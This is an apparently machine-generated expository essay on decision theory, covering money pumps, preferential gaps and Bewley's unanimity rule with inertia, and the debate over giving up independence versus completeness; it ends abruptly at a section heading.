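# Money pumps and dynamic consistency for agents that act only when all their models agree

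## Preferences that need every model's agreement, and what a money pump is

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when it doesn't know what will happen. The textbook agent assigns a single probability to each event, works out the expected value of each option (the payoffs weighted by their probabilities), and takes the option with the highest. Much work in economics, statistics and philosophy starts from the objection that this demands more precision than anyone has. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) asks how likely it is that global mean temperature will have risen by more than four degrees by 2080 and, if the answer is 0.75, why it isn't 0.75001. An agent with no good reply might instead keep a set of probability models it considers plausible, and count one option as better than another only when it has a higher expected value under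 all of them.

An agent that prefers one option to another only when all its models agree will often have no view about which of two options is better. Critics think the right series of trades can make such an agent pay for something it already had or turn down a guaranteed profit. The dispute is partly about dynamic consistency, which means agreement between what a plan prescribes in advance and what the agent prefers when the time comes to act.

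### One agent, two models

Suppose an agent cares only about money and is unsure only about whether it will rain tomorrow. Its model set Π has two members. The probability of rain is 3/4 under π₁ and 1/4 under π₂. A rain ticket pays 4 if it rains and nothing otherwise, so its expected value is 3 under π₁ and 1 under π₂. A dry ticket pays 4 if it doesn't rain and nothing otherwise, so its expected value is 1 under π₁ and 3 under π₂. As pairs of expected values under π₁ and π₂, the agent's options are nothing (0, 0), the rain ticket (3, 1) and the dry ticket (1, 3).

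The unanimity rule is that the agent prefers f to g if and only if f has the higher expected value under every model in the set:

E_π(f) > E_π(g) for every π in Π.

So the agent prefers either ticket to nothing. It has no preference between the two tickets, because the rain ticket has the higher expected value under π₁ and the dry ticket has the higher expected value under π₂. An agent with a single probability of 1/2 for rain would value both tickets at 2 and be indifferent between them, but this agent has no weights for averaging the values 3 and 1. Hill (2016) calls the unanimity model that Truman Bewley proposed in *Knightian Decision Theory* (1986) the benchmark for incomplete preferences under uncertainty. Bewley's model keeps all the standard axioms of expected utility except completeness.

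Completeness is the axiom that, for any two options, the agent regards at least one as at least as good as the other. If it regards each as at least as good as the other, it is indifferent. Under the unanimity rule, the agent is indifferent when the two options have exactly equal expected values under every model, which is rare. If it regards neither as at least as good as the other, it has a preferential gap, and its preferences are incomplete.

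### Telling a gap from a tie

A gap and a tie look alike from the outside, since in both cases the agent might take either option. Gustafsson (2022) points out in *Money-Pump Arguments* that relabelling all the ties of an agent with complete preferences as gaps would not make the agent any easier to exploit. The distinction is empty unless a gap has some effect that a tie doesn't.

A gap between two options remains when one of them improves slightly. For example, the agent has no preference between A, a rain ticket with a fee of 0.5, and B, the dry ticket. Waiving the fee turns A into A+, the plain rain ticket, and the agent still has no preference between A+ and B.

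| Option | If it rains | If it stays dry | Expected value under π₁ | Expected value under π₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A+ (rain ticket) | 4 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| A (rain ticket with a fee) | 3.5 | −0.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| B (dry ticket) | 0 | 4 | 1 | 3 |

A+ is better than A whatever the weather, but the agent still doesn't prefer it to B. The improvement would have to exceed 2.5 for the rain ticket to beat B under π₂ as well. If A and B had been tied, the extra half would have been enough to make the agent prefer A+ to B. This is the small-improvement test, and it doesn't require probabilities. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007), Kay can't rank a six-day beach holiday with her children against a two-month painting course, and she still can't when the holiday is extended to seven days.

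In *Small amendment arguments*, van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2024) prove that the test is valid exactly when the three options satisfy a kind of transitivity: if the agent prefers A+ to A and is indifferent between A and B, it must prefer A+ to B. An observer who sees only that some preferences are missing can't be sure that this condition holds. The agent might prefer A+ to A but be indifferent between A and B and between A+ and B. That ranking is odd, but it is complete and contains no cycle. So the test alone doesn't establish incompleteness. Van Hees and colleagues add that incompleteness, where it exists, need not make rational choice impossible.

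The worry about the premise doesn't apply to the agent with two models. That agent is indifferent between two options only when they have equal expected values under every model, so anything that beats A under every model also beats whatever is tied with A. The gaps in its preferences are therefore real gaps rather than indifference, but this doesn't show whether they harm the agent.

### The classic money pump

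A money pump is a series of choices in which an agent pays for, or gives up, something it could have kept for free. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits the argument to Donald Davidson, J. McKinsey and Patrick Suppes, who published it in 1955. Gustafsson tells it as a story about a corrupt dean. A candidate has an offer of a full professorship at $5,000. He prefers an assistant professorship at $6,000 because it pays a lot more. He prefers an associate professorship at $5,500 to the assistant professorship because the title is better and the pay only slightly worse, and he prefers the full professorship to the associate professorship for the same reason. The dean charges him $20 per switch. After three switches, the candidate has his original offer back and $60 less, and the dean can repeat the cycle.

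The argument is that if some possible situation would make an agent pay for what it could have kept, the structure of its preferences is flawed, even if the situation is as unlikely as meeting a dean like this. This applies only if the agent knows the whole series of offers in advance, because losing money to somebody who knows more than you do is not a sign of irrationality.

The dean's scheme needs a cycle of preferences, and the unanimity rule can't produce one. If f has a higher expected value than g under every model, and g has a higher one than h under every model, then f has a higher one than h under every model. The agent therefore can't prefer h to f, so critics of incomplete preferences need a different scheme.

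### From A+ to B to A

These preferences allow a simple money pump. Suppose the agent starts with A+, the plain rain ticket, and is offered B in exchange, then A in exchange for B. It has no preference between A+ and B, or between B and A, so its preferences permit both trades. If it makes both, it ends up with the same rain ticket it started with, but now with a fee of 0.5.

Gustafsson calls this the Single-Souring Money Pump, because a slightly worse version of an option is called a souring of it. A slightly better version is called a sweetening. The pump is possible because B is unranked against both the better and the worse version of the other ticket, which is also what the small-improvement test detects.

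John Broome's example of Abraham, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells, has this structure but doesn't involve money. Abraham can't rank obeying God against saving Isaac. He sets out for the mountain, which is permissible. At the foot of the mountain he turns back, which also seems permissible. But turning back there is definitely worse than never having set out, because by then he has badly damaged his son's trust.

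An agent could also refuse the first trade. Bewley assumes inertia, meaning that the agent accepts an alternative only if it prefers it to the status quo. Such an agent would keep A+.

### Four ways of walking through a tree

Decision theorists draw such a series as a tree. Squares mark the points where the agent chooses, branches are its options, and the tips are the outcomes. Here, the agent either keeps A+ at the first square, which ends the series, or accepts B and moves to a second square, where it either keeps B or takes A. A plan specifies what to do at every choice point that may arise, and the plans here end in A+, B or A.

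Many trees also contain circles, where chance picks the branch and the agent learns something. The agent then updates model by model, conditioning each model in the set separately on the evidence by Bayes' rule. For example, if a model assigned a hypothesis a probability of 0.9 conditional on an experiment succeeding, it assigns the hypothesis 0.9 once the experiment has succeeded, and every other model moves to its own conditional probability.

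What an agent does in a decision tree depends on how it treats its own future choices. Hey and Lotito (2018), in *Naive, resolute or sophisticated?*, give the three usual responses for an agent whose plans conflict with its later preferences. It can ignore the conflict (naive), refuse to let it affect what it does (resolute), or take it into account (sophisticated). Gustafsson also distinguishes naive choice from myopic choice.

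A myopic agent treats each choice as its last. It has no preference between A+ and B, or between B and A, so it may well trade A+ for B and then B for A, even though A is worse than A+.

A naive agent looks at all the plans still open and follows one that looks best now, without asking whether it will later stick to it. At the first square, it would never adopt the plan that ends in A, because it prefers keeping A+. The plan that ends in B is acceptable, so it may trade A+ for B, intending to stop there. At the second square, A+ is no longer available. The agent prefers none of the remaining options to A, so it may now take A and end up with an outcome it would have rejected at the start.

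Sophisticated choice means predicting one's later choices and adapting to them, usually by backward induction. The agent works out what it would do at the last decision, takes that as given, and then considers the decision before it. The dean's candidate avoids the money pump this way. He predicts that he would accept the third trade, so accepting the second would leave him with the full professorship he started with, minus the fees. He prefers the assistant professorship to that, so he stops after one switch.

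With a preferential gap, backward induction can't predict the agent's last choice, because its preferences don't determine whether it would keep B or take A. Gustafsson proposes a precautionary version, in which the agent should keep A+ because trading it away can't lead to anything the agent prefers to A+ and might lead to A, which it likes less. This blocks the pump. It also rules out ending with B, but that is no great sacrifice because the agent didn't prefer B to A+.

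Finally, a resolute agent adopts a plan and keeps to it. It ends with A+ or B, depending on the plan, and never with A. This takes little resolve, which I think is important.

To be resolute, the dean's candidate has to turn down a trade that he wants at that moment, whereas the agent with a gap only has to turn down a trade that it neither wants nor objects to. The agent's later preferences don't support its plan, but they never contradict it.

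### Forced losses, permitted losses and missed gains

A money pump is forcing if the agent's preferences require each losing step, and non-forcing if they merely permit it. Cyclic preferences are open to forcing pumps even when the agent has foresight. In one of Gustafsson's schemes, adapted to the dean example, the candidate holds the full professorship and the dean first offers to go away for a small fee. If the candidate declines, the dean offers him the associate professorship, and if he declines that too, the assistant professorship. Reasoning backwards, the candidate sees that he would accept the assistant professorship at the last offer, and would therefore accept the associate professorship at the offer before. The opening offer is then a choice between a full professorship less a small fee and an associate professorship, so he pays the fee, even though he could have kept the full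 professorship for free by declining all three offers.

The route from A+ to B to A is non-forcing. An exploiter can't rely on it, because the agent may stop at B, and then the exploiter has only swapped a dry ticket for a rain ticket. Van Hees and colleagues write that preferences are safe from money pumps if they contain no loop with a strict preference in it. The agent with two models has no such loop and is safe from pumps that run on cycles, but it can still lose its half by way of B. Whether anyone can force this loss is in dispute, and Gustafsson has built longer schemes that are supposed to do so.

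A sure loss is a total result that is negative in every possible state of the world. The two trades from A+ to A produce a sure loss because together they lower the agent's payoff by 0.5 whether or not it rains.

An agent forgoes a sure gain when it ends with nothing although an available plan would have made money in every possible state. Suppose the agent holds nothing and can buy a rain ticket for 1.5 and then a dry ticket for 1.5. Each purchase alone has a positive expected value under one model and a negative one under the other, so the agent may refuse both. Buying both would have cost 3 and returned 4 whether or not it rained.

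Opinions differ on how bad that is. Gustafsson counts only exploitation as a sign of irrationality, because of a case with infinitely many offers. At each step, an agent can stop and keep the money it has or go on and get more, but if it never stops, it must return everything and pay a penalty. Wherever it stops, it would have had more money by going one step further, so even an agent that simply prefers more money to less has to forgo a sure gain. This is a fair point about endless series, but the two tickets involve only two offers, and an agent with a single probability for rain would always have bought at least one ticket.

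## Bewley's rule of 1986: keep the status quo unless every model favours the change

An agent follows Bewley's rule when it turns down the rain ticket and the dry ticket because neither purchase is an improvement under both models. Truman Bewley, an economist at Yale, proposed the rule in a discussion paper in November 1986, and a journal printed the paper almost unchanged in 2002 as *Knightian decision theory. Part I*. The title refers to the economist Frank Knight, who in 1921 distinguished risk, where people know the probabilities, from uncertainty, where they don't.

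Bewley wanted to explain why people often disagree about decisions but, outside casinos and racetracks, rarely bet on it. Suppose two people have the same goals, options and information, but make different decisions. If each has a single probability for every event, and those probabilities settle what is best, then their probabilities must differ, and there is a bet that both would be glad to make with each other. Ranges of probabilities would explain why such bets are rare, because two people would then bet on an event only if one person's lowest probability for it were above the other's highest. An agent whose models put the probability of rain at 1/4 and 3/4 won't bet on rain with anyone whose own range overlaps with that.

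### What the theory keeps and what it drops

Bewley starts from the axioms that Francis Anscombe and Robert Aumann published in 1963 as a reworking of Leonard Savage's theory of expected utility. An option is a list of payoffs in utility, one for each state of the world. He keeps the assumptions that preference is transitive, that no option is better than itself, that an option gets better if it gives more utility in some state and no less in any other, and that a small enough change to an option doesn't overturn a preference. The agent also uses objective probabilities where it has them, and once it knows that an event has happened, it ignores payoffs in states outside that event.

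The assumption that does most of the work is independence. If the agent prefers y to z, it also prefers a lottery between x and y to the same lottery with z in place of y, and the reverse holds too. Bewley drops completeness. What follows is his Theorem 1: there is a closed convex set Π of probability distributions such that, for every event B, the agent prefers x to y given B if and only if

E_π[x | B] > E_π[y | B] for every π in Π.

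Bewley derives the unanimity rule from the axioms. All the models in Π agree on events with known probabilities, and each gives every possible event a positive probability. If Π has just one member, preferences are complete and the theory is expected utility theory.

A set is convex if it contains every mixture of its members. The set with only π₁ and π₂ isn't convex, but adding all the rain probabilities between 1/4 and 3/4 wouldn't change any preference, because a trade's gain under a mixture of two models is a weighted average of its gains under each. If both gains are positive, the average is too.

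The proof is mostly geometry. By independence, the agent prefers x to y exactly when it prefers the difference x − y to nothing, so the set of gambles it prefers to nothing determines the whole ranking. This set contains every gamble with something to gain and nothing to lose. It also contains the sum of any two of its members and every positive multiple of a member, but it doesn't contain zero. By a standard theorem about convex sets, such a set is the overlap of many half-spaces. Each half-space consists of the gambles with a positive expected value under one probability distribution, and Π is the set of those distributions.

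Bewley credits the substance of the theorem to Aumann and to the statisticians Cedric Smith and Peter Walley, and regards only the emphasis on inertia as new. He doesn't think the axioms describe people accurately, and says he keeps them for their normative appeal and "not because I believe them".

### Inertia is optional

Theorem 1 covers what the agent prefers but not what it does when it prefers neither option, so its choice between A+ and B would be arbitrary. Inertia settles some of these cases, because the agent keeps what it has unless an alternative is better under every model. With the two rain models, an agent without a rain ticket will pay anything below 1 for one, and an agent with a ticket will sell it for anything above 3. At prices between 1 and 3, the agent neither buys nor sells.

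The rule is sensible in some situations. *Twofold Multiprior Preferences and Failures of Contingent Reasoning* (2020) gives the example of an established medical treatment and a new alternative, where one might want good reasons before switching. But Bewley says that rationality doesn't require the rule. He counts a person as rational if they do the best they can, with reason and the available information, to further their own interests and values. A person can do this whether they keep an option or swap it for another that they can't rank against it. He calls inertia "an extra assumption which is consistent with rationality".

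Bewley contrasts this with a definition on which all behaviour must serve some preference. On that view, an agent that keeps A+ when it could have B has shown that it prefers A+, so its preferences can't be incomplete. Bewley objects that treating every choice as proof of a preference makes everybody rational by definition. The theory can avoid this only by requiring choices to be consistent, and people's everyday choices often aren't.

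Bewley added inertia for economic reasons. He says he arrived at the theory out of "exasperation and defeat" after trying to explain rigid wages and layoffs by other means. Inertia might also explain why some insurance markets don't exist, and *Intertemporal Equilibria with Knightian Uncertainty* (Dana and Riedel, 2010) shows how it could. In the paper's market model, agents with incomplete preferences and no inertia have a huge number of possible equilibria, and in many of them agents have swapped their endowments for plans they can't compare with what they gave up. With inertia, agents insure fully against risks with known probabilities but may stay uninsured against uncertain ones. This is because each agent has some optimistic model on which its uninsured endowment is worth more than full insurance, and it trades only if all its models favour the trade.

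Ortoleva's *Status quo bias, multiple priors and uncertainty aversion* argues in the other direction, starting from an agent's preferences under each possible status quo and deriving a set of models from them. The agent gives up the status quo only for an alternative with a higher expected utility under every model in the set. *Choices without preferences* (*Psychological Review*, 2025) applies a rational analysis of incomplete preferences to behaviour that psychologists usually treat as anomalous, including people's tendency to keep what they have.

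It is less clear what the status quo is. The textbook agent chooses one plan at the start of its life that covers everything that might happen, so nothing that comes later is really an alternative to what it has. Bewley gives three accounts of how inertia could still apply.

### New options that come as a surprise

In the simplest version, an option is new if the agent had given its appearance a probability of zero. The agent begins with an undominated plan, meaning that no other plan has a higher expected value under every model. If something then happens that wasn't in its decision tree, its existing plan is the status quo, and it switches to another plan only if that plan has a higher expected value under every model in the new situation.

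Bewley argues that an agent can rationally give zero probability to something that then happens, as long as it had no good reason to doubt that assumption. This seems right for an agent that is surprised by a stranger's offer once in a while, but it is harder to accept for one that meets strangers with offers every week.

### New options that the agent foresees

In Bewley's next version, the agent anticipates new options. A new batch of possible actions arrives in each period, the payoffs from the batches add up, and the agent can leave any batch unused for a payoff of zero. A plan has the inertia property if, at every point, it either leaves the new batch unused or does better under every model than the same plan would with that batch unused.

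Sometimes no undominated plan has the inertia property. Bewley mentions that trivial examples show this, and the two tickets at 1.5 each are one such example. Neither purchase is an improvement under both models, even once the agent has made the other. The only plan with the inertia property is therefore to refuse both tickets, and buying both dominates refusing both.

Theorem 3 gives conditions under which the conflict can't arise. The main one is an independence assumption about events, unrelated to the independence axiom above. The payoff from one batch must not depend on what the agent does with another, and what the agent has observed by the time a batch arrives must carry no information about that batch's payoffs. The model set Π must also be rich enough that, for any choice of one plausible probability distribution per batch, it contains a model that combines them and treats the batches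 as independent. Under these assumptions and a technical condition, at least one plan is undominated and has the inertia property.

To see why this helps, suppose the dry ticket is replaced by one that pays 4 if the home team wins tomorrow's match, also priced at 1.5, and that the probability of a win also lies between 1/4 and 3/4. Π then contains a model on which rain and a home win each have a probability of 1/4. Under that model each ticket loses 0.5 on average and the pair loses 1. Refusing both is therefore the best plan under that model, so no other plan can be better under every model. With the rain and dry tickets, no model makes refusing both the best plan, because a low probability of rain means a high probability of dry weather.

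Bewley's proof generalises this. He treats each batch as a separate decision problem. If no plan for the batch dominates leaving it unused, the agent leaves it unused. Otherwise, it picks an undominated plan that beats leaving it unused under every model. The agent's choice for each batch is then the best available under at least one model. The independence assumption lets Bewley combine these models into a single model in Π under which the whole plan is best, so no other plan can dominate it.

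He suspects weaker conditions would be enough, but thinks some assumption about independence is necessary. This limits the result, because the offers in a money pump usually depend on the same event. In the series from A+ to B to A, every trade depends on the same rain.

### Plans that leave things out

Nobody can plan for everything. In Bewley's loosest version of inertia, an agent that hasn't planned for a new option uses it only if that looks like an improvement when the agent becomes aware of it. Bewley gives an example in which this behaviour can't be defended by saying that unlikely offers aren't worth planning for.

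A person spends money in periods 0 and 2, and gets utility log(1 + x) from spending x in either. Their income arrives in period 2, and is 3 in a low-income state L and 5 in a high-income state H. They can borrow against it in period 0 without interest. They think the probability of L is between 1/6 and 1/3. In period 1, with a small probability α, someone offers them insurance that pays two units in state L for each unit they give up in state H.

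Suppose they ignore the insurance and choose the loan that is best if the probability of L is 1/3. They borrow 2, which leaves 1 to spend in state L and 3 in state H. Without insurance, this plan is undominated. If they are then offered insurance, buying a little is a gain if the probability of L is 1/3 and a loss if it is 1/6, so under the inertia rule they refuse.

They could instead have borrowed slightly more at the start and planned to buy the same amount of insurance if the offer came. The table gives the gain in expected utility per unit of a very small change. The gain varies linearly between the two columns, so checking those two columns is enough.

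| Change | Probability of L is 1/6 | Probability of L is 1/3 |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the original loan, insure when the offer comes | −1/48 | 1/12 |
| Borrow more, insure when the offer comes | 1/48 | 1/12 |
| Borrow more, no offer comes | 1/24 | 0 |

Borrowing more does no first-order harm if the offer doesn't come, and it helps under every model if the offer does come. So for any α above zero, a small enough extra loan with a plan to insure beats the original plan under every model. The person made a mistake by their own standards when they ignored an unlikely offer.

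Bewley suggests that if the person had instead chosen the loan that is best for some probability below 1/3, they could rationally plan to skip the insurance, provided α was small enough. This seems to hold only for loans that are best for a probability of up to about 1/5. For probabilities between about 1/5 and 1/3, the person can borrow slightly more, in proportion to α, insure if the offer comes, and still gain under every model.

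Bewley concludes that the loose version needs a defence from bounded rationality, the limits on what a real agent can work out. He thinks imagination is what limits people in planning their lives, so faster computers wouldn't help. A sensible person would use a rule of thumb to solve a simplified version of their problem at each stage. They would keep the rule as long as it gave an undominated plan in the current simplified problem, and otherwise replace it with one whose plan was better under every model. The sequel, *Knightian Decision Theory, Part II. Intertemporal Problems* (Bewley 1987), shows that in certain circumstances an agent can get an undominated plan from a limited calculation in each period that ignores the distant future. But the insurance example shows that agents can't always ignore unlikely offers.

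### Why accepted trades can't add up to a loss

Bewley claims that any of his versions of inertia prevents money pumps. When offers come as a surprise, each option the agent accepts becomes its new status quo. Bewley concedes that when the agent foresees the offers, some of its successive choices might be intransitive, but says that an undominated plan still keeps it from becoming a money pump.

He states this without a formal proof, but for an agent that compares each offer with what it currently holds, the proof is short. Let the agent start with f₀ and accept n trades, which leave it in turn with f₁, f₂ and so on up to fₙ. It accepts a trade only if the trade has a positive expected value under every model, so E_π(fᵢ) − E_π(fᵢ₋₁) > 0 for every π in Π and every trade i. Take any one model π and add up these gains. Everything in the middle cancels:

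[E_π(f₁) − E_π(f₀)] + [E_π(f₂) − E_π(f₁)] + … + [E_π(fₙ) − E_π(fₙ₋₁)] = E_π(fₙ) − E_π(f₀).

Every bracket on the left is positive, so the right-hand side is too. This holds for every π in Π, so the agent prefers what it ends up with to what it had at the start.

Now suppose the trades had brought the agent back to f₀ minus some fees c. The right-hand side would be −c, which isn't positive even when c is zero, so this can't happen. A sure loss is also impossible, because an option that pays less than f₀ in every state has a lower expected value under every model. This holds for any number of trades, however much the exploiter knows about the agent. The agent can still lose money through bad luck, for example if it pays 0.5 for a rain ticket and the day stays dry.

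In the case from the previous section, the agent holds A+ and the exploiter offers to swap it for B. The agent refuses because the swap would lower the expected value under π₁ from 3 to 1, so the pump stops at its first step. If the agent held B instead, it would also refuse to swap it for A, because that would lower the expected value under π₂ from 3 to 0.5.

Foresight without inertia gives weaker protection than Bewley's remark suggests. An agent that knows about both offers in advance won't adopt the plan that ends in A, but if it starts towards B and then plans again, it may still take A, as the naive agent does. It can avoid this by treating its original plan as the status quo and abandoning that plan only for something better under every model. An undominated plan therefore blocks the pump only if the agent has the small amount of inertia needed to keep to it.

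If the offers come as a surprise and the agent has no inertia, it may well swap A+ for B and then B for A. It needn't have been irrational at any point by Bewley's definition. The money-pump argument doesn't count against the agent either, because the agent couldn't foresee the series of offers.

### What the proof depends on

The word "every" in the unanimity rule is essential. *Partially rational preferences under ambiguity* (2025) compares Bewley's rule with the justifiable preferences of Ehud Lehrer and Roee Teper, under which f is at least as good as g if at least one model ranks it so. Justifiable preferences are complete but not transitive. An agent that traded on them would swap A+ for B because of π₂, then B for A because of π₁, and end up 0.5 poorer whatever the weather.

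*When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (2025) discusses a generalisation that softens Bewley's rule by letting models count to different degrees, instead of being either in the set or out of it. The resulting preferences are transitive only if they are Bewley's preferences. If an agent overlooks small losses under some of its models, those losses can add up to a large one over a long series of trades.

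By contrast, letting the agent accept trades that leave it exactly as well off under some models is harmless. John Wentworth's *Why subagents?* describes an agent like this as a committee that approves a trade only if no member ends up worse off by their own utility function. The sum in the proof is then zero or more, so the agent might trade its way back to where it started, but only without losing money. Wentworth also claims that such a committee doesn't throw away resources, but the proof doesn't support that.

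The proof covers only the trades that the agent accepts, not the gains it misses by refusing, such as when two offers are profitable together but not one at a time. A comment on *Why not subagents* gives the related example of an agent that holds A and can swap it for B, and then B for A+. If the agent trades only for what it strictly prefers to its current option, it keeps A and never gets A+, which is better than A.

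The proof also assumes that the set of models stays the same throughout. In Bewley's theory a surprise can change the set, and then two unanimous trades can add up to a sure loss. Suppose an agent holds A+ and puts the probability of rain between 0.2 and 0.4. B is worth at least 2.4 under every model and A+ at most 1.6, so the agent accepts B. Then a surprise moves the range to between 0.6 and 0.8. Now A is worth at least 1.9 and B at most 1.6, so the agent accepts A and ends up 0.5 worse off than when it started, whether or not it rains. An agent whose single probability jumped from 0.3 to 0.7 would have made the same two trades, so incompleteness isn't the cause. Whether this can happen to an agent that foresees what it might learn, and updates each model by Bayes' rule, is a separate question.

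## Giving up independence compared with giving up completeness, 1988 to 2026

Bewley kept the independence axiom and gave up completeness, whereas many other theories of choice under uncertainty rank all options and give up independence. Since 1988, philosophers and economists have argued about which approach is safer for an agent that faces a series of choices.

Both kinds of theory try to make sense of ambiguity, which is uncertainty about an event when the evidence doesn't settle its probability. In *Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking*, Elga and Gustafsson (2026) give the example of a patient choosing between three medical procedures, each of which either cures or kills. Doctors have studied one well and know that it works half the time. The other two are new, and all anyone knows is that exactly one of them would work. A patient who prefers the well-studied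 procedure to each of the new ones is ambiguity-averse. No single probability function can explain this preference, because the new procedures' probabilities of working must add up to 1, so at least one of them must be 1/2 or more.

### Two ways to make room for ambiguity

Independence means that mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportions, never changes which of them the agent prefers.

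Let H be the proposition that a fair coin lands heads and U the proposition that a new drug works. Under every model in the agent's set, H has a probability of 0.5 and is independent of U. The probability of U, written u, varies between 0.3 and 0.7 across the models. A bet pays 100 if it wins and nothing if it loses.

One way to handle this is Γ-maximin, which ranks options by their lowest expected value across the models and picks the highest. The bet on H is worth 50 and the bets on and against U are worth 30 each, so the agent prefers the bet on H. The ranking is complete because every option gets a single number.

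But the ranking violates independence. Suppose the bet on U paid 1 more in every state. It would be worth 31, and the agent would prefer it to the bet against U, which is worth 30. If each of these bets is then mixed half and half with the original bet on U, the improved bet becomes a lottery worth 30.5. The bet against U becomes a lottery worth 50, because a model that gives one half a low expected payoff gives the other half a high one. The agent's preference has reversed, although both options were mixed with the same bet.

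The unanimity rule can't produce this reversal. Under any model π, mixing X and Y with the same Z just shrinks the difference between them:

E_π[pX + (1 − p)Z] − E_π[pY + (1 − p)Z] = p(E_π[X] − E_π[Y]).

If the difference was positive under every model, it still is. However, the agent can't rank the bet on H against the bet on U, because the first is worth 50 and the second is worth anything from 30 to 70, depending on the model. If the agent has inertia, it will keep whichever bet it has, but it doesn't share the patient's strict preference for known odds.

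### Hammond's argument against both

The economist Peter Hammond argued in 1988 that a rational agent can't give up either independence or completeness. According to the philosopher Isaac Levi, Hammond starts from the idea that people value acts by their consequences, and thinks that working out its implications would settle much of the dispute about independence and ordering (completeness and transitivity together). Hammond's main assumption, which he calls consequentialism, is roughly that a series of choices in a decision tree is acceptable if and only if the matching plan would be acceptable to an agent that picked a whole plan at the start. He also requires the agent to behave at each choice point as it would if the tree began there.

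These two requirements lead to independence. Suppose an agent chooses X over Y. Now suppose a chance event comes first, which gives the agent Z with probability 1 − p and otherwise lets it choose between X and Y. If it reaches the choice, it picks X, as it would if the tree began there. By consequentialism, it must then pick the lottery between X and Z over the lottery between Y and Z in a direct choice between them.

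The same requirements rule out preferential gaps. The agent that trades its rain ticket A+ for the dry ticket B, and then B for A, finds each trade acceptable but would reject a plan to swap A+ for A.

Hammond's argument therefore does not help to decide between the two kinds of theory. It also does not distinguish between a loss that the agent's preferences merely allow and one that they cause. Steele, in *What are the minimal requirements of rational choice?* (2010), criticises the argument and offers a replacement based on sure losses, which she thinks serves Hammond's aims better. Hammond still defends the approach, and in *Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences* (2022) he develops it for an unrestricted range of finite decision trees.

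### Seidenfeld's tree

Seidenfeld (1988), in *Decision Theory Without "Independence" or Without "Ordering"*, argued that it matters which axiom an agent gives up. The journal printed replies from Hammond and the philosopher Edward McClennen, and its *Editors' Note* sets out the three positions. Seidenfeld would give up ordering, as Levi's theory does, because giving up independence leads to a kind of sequential incoherence that Levi's theory avoids. McClennen would give up independence, and Hammond would give up neither.

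Seidenfeld's result concerns agents with a complete ranking of lotteries that combine uncertain states with known probabilities. These agents prefer lotteries with better chances of better prizes, have preferences that satisfy a continuity condition, and reason backwards from the last choice. As Elga and Gustafsson summarise it, if ambiguity aversion makes such agents violate independence, they will sometimes make a series of choices whose result they initially ranked below one that a different series would have secured.

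A small decision tree shows how this happens to a Γ-maximin agent. At the start, the agent can take 45 or let someone toss the coin. After the toss, the agent chooses between 35 in cash and a bet. The bet is on U if the coin lands heads and against U if it lands tails.

| Plan | Expected value if u = 0.3 | Expected value if u = 0.7 | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take 45 at the start | 45 | 45 | 45 |
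| Toss, then hold the bet | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Toss, then take the cash | 35 | 35 | 35 |

The best plan at the start is to toss the coin and hold the bet. This is worth 50 under every model because the coin decides whether the agent bets on U or against it. But once the coin has landed, the agent has one particular bet, worth 30, and prefers the 35. A sophisticated agent foresees this and takes the 45, so it never carries out the plan it ranked highest.

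Seidenfeld's objection is about ties. If the cash is lowered from 35 to 30, the agent is indifferent between the bet and the cash after the toss. If the toss leads only to the bets, tossing is worth 50 and the agent tosses. If it leads only to the cash, tossing is worth 30 and the agent takes the 45. Its first choice therefore depends on which option follows the toss, even though it will be indifferent between them by then. Seidenfeld thinks that for a coherent agent, whether a plan is admissible shouldn't change when something at a later choice point is replaced by something the agent finds equally good there. Steele thinks that critics have misidentified the crux of his argument and that it's more persuasive than they assume. She thinks the critical issue is how to model an agent's future choices between branches it is indifferent between.

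An agent whose preferences are incomplete but satisfy independence passes this test. Options tied under the unanimity rule have the same value under every model, so swapping one for the other anywhere in a tree leaves the expected value of every plan unchanged. The same goes for Levi's rule, which permits an option if it is best under at least one model. The bet on U isn't tied with 30 in cash or with any other amount.

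The difference is real, but the unanimity agent passes partly because it has so few ties. When the cash is 35, it also prefers tossing and holding the bet to taking 45. After the toss it has a gap between the bet and the cash, so its preferences allow it to take the cash. It would then have 35 when it could have had 45, a loss of 10 in every state. The Γ-maximin agent later prefers to abandon its best plan, while the unanimity agent's later preferences only allow it to do so. Inertia is enough to keep the unanimity agent to its plan if it treats that plan as the status quo.

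### What McClennen, Machina and Rabinowicz reject

McClennen objected that Seidenfeld's substitution principle begs the question. Someone who rejects independence already thinks that two equally good options can contribute differently to a larger lottery, so they have no reason to accept that the options are interchangeable inside a tree. McClennen also rejects the assumption that an agent must treat each choice point as the start of a new tree. His resolute agent adopts the plan worth 50 and holds the bet after the toss because the plan requires it.

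The economist Mark Machina rejects the same assumption for a different reason. In a 1989 article he argued that an agent who violates independence shouldn't ignore the risks it has already borne. He imagines a mother with one indivisible treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She doesn't mind which of them gets it but would rather toss a coin than hand it to either. Abigail wins the toss, and Benjamin asks for another, pointing out that his mother prefers a toss to giving Abigail the treat. She refuses because he's had his chance.

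The mother seems sensible, but it isn't clear that her case carries over to the bets. A treat that Abigail wins in a fair toss is arguably a different outcome from one her mother gives her, and if so, the mother doesn't violate independence. But the agent in Seidenfeld's tree cares only about money. The bet against U was a useful hedge before the toss, but after heads the agent will never hold it. Machina's argument requires the agent to keep valuing the bet on U as part of a hedged pair even then.

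Rabinowicz (1995) argues in *To Have One's Cake and Eat It, Too* that foresight and commitment to a plan are compatible, contrary to McClennen and Machina. In what he calls wise choice, an agent predicts what it will do later but also lets its later preferences adjust to the plan it has chosen. This means rejecting separability, the assumption that what it's rational to do from some point onwards doesn't depend on what came before or might have happened instead. He also disagrees with Hammond, because he rejects the assumption that a decision tree is equivalent to a single choice among plans.

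Seidenfeld tried to answer the charge of begging the question by deriving the substitution principle from backward induction, assuming that the agent has one fixed ranking of plans. Rabinowicz replied that the derivation is invalid. Seidenfeld answered that it was meant only for agents whose preferences are stable throughout the series of choices. *Preference stability and substitution of indifferents* (Rabinowicz 2000) then examined what stability means. This matters because an agent can have a stable ranking of whole plans even though its ranking of the remaining options depends on how it reached them.

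### Elga and Gustafsson's money pump

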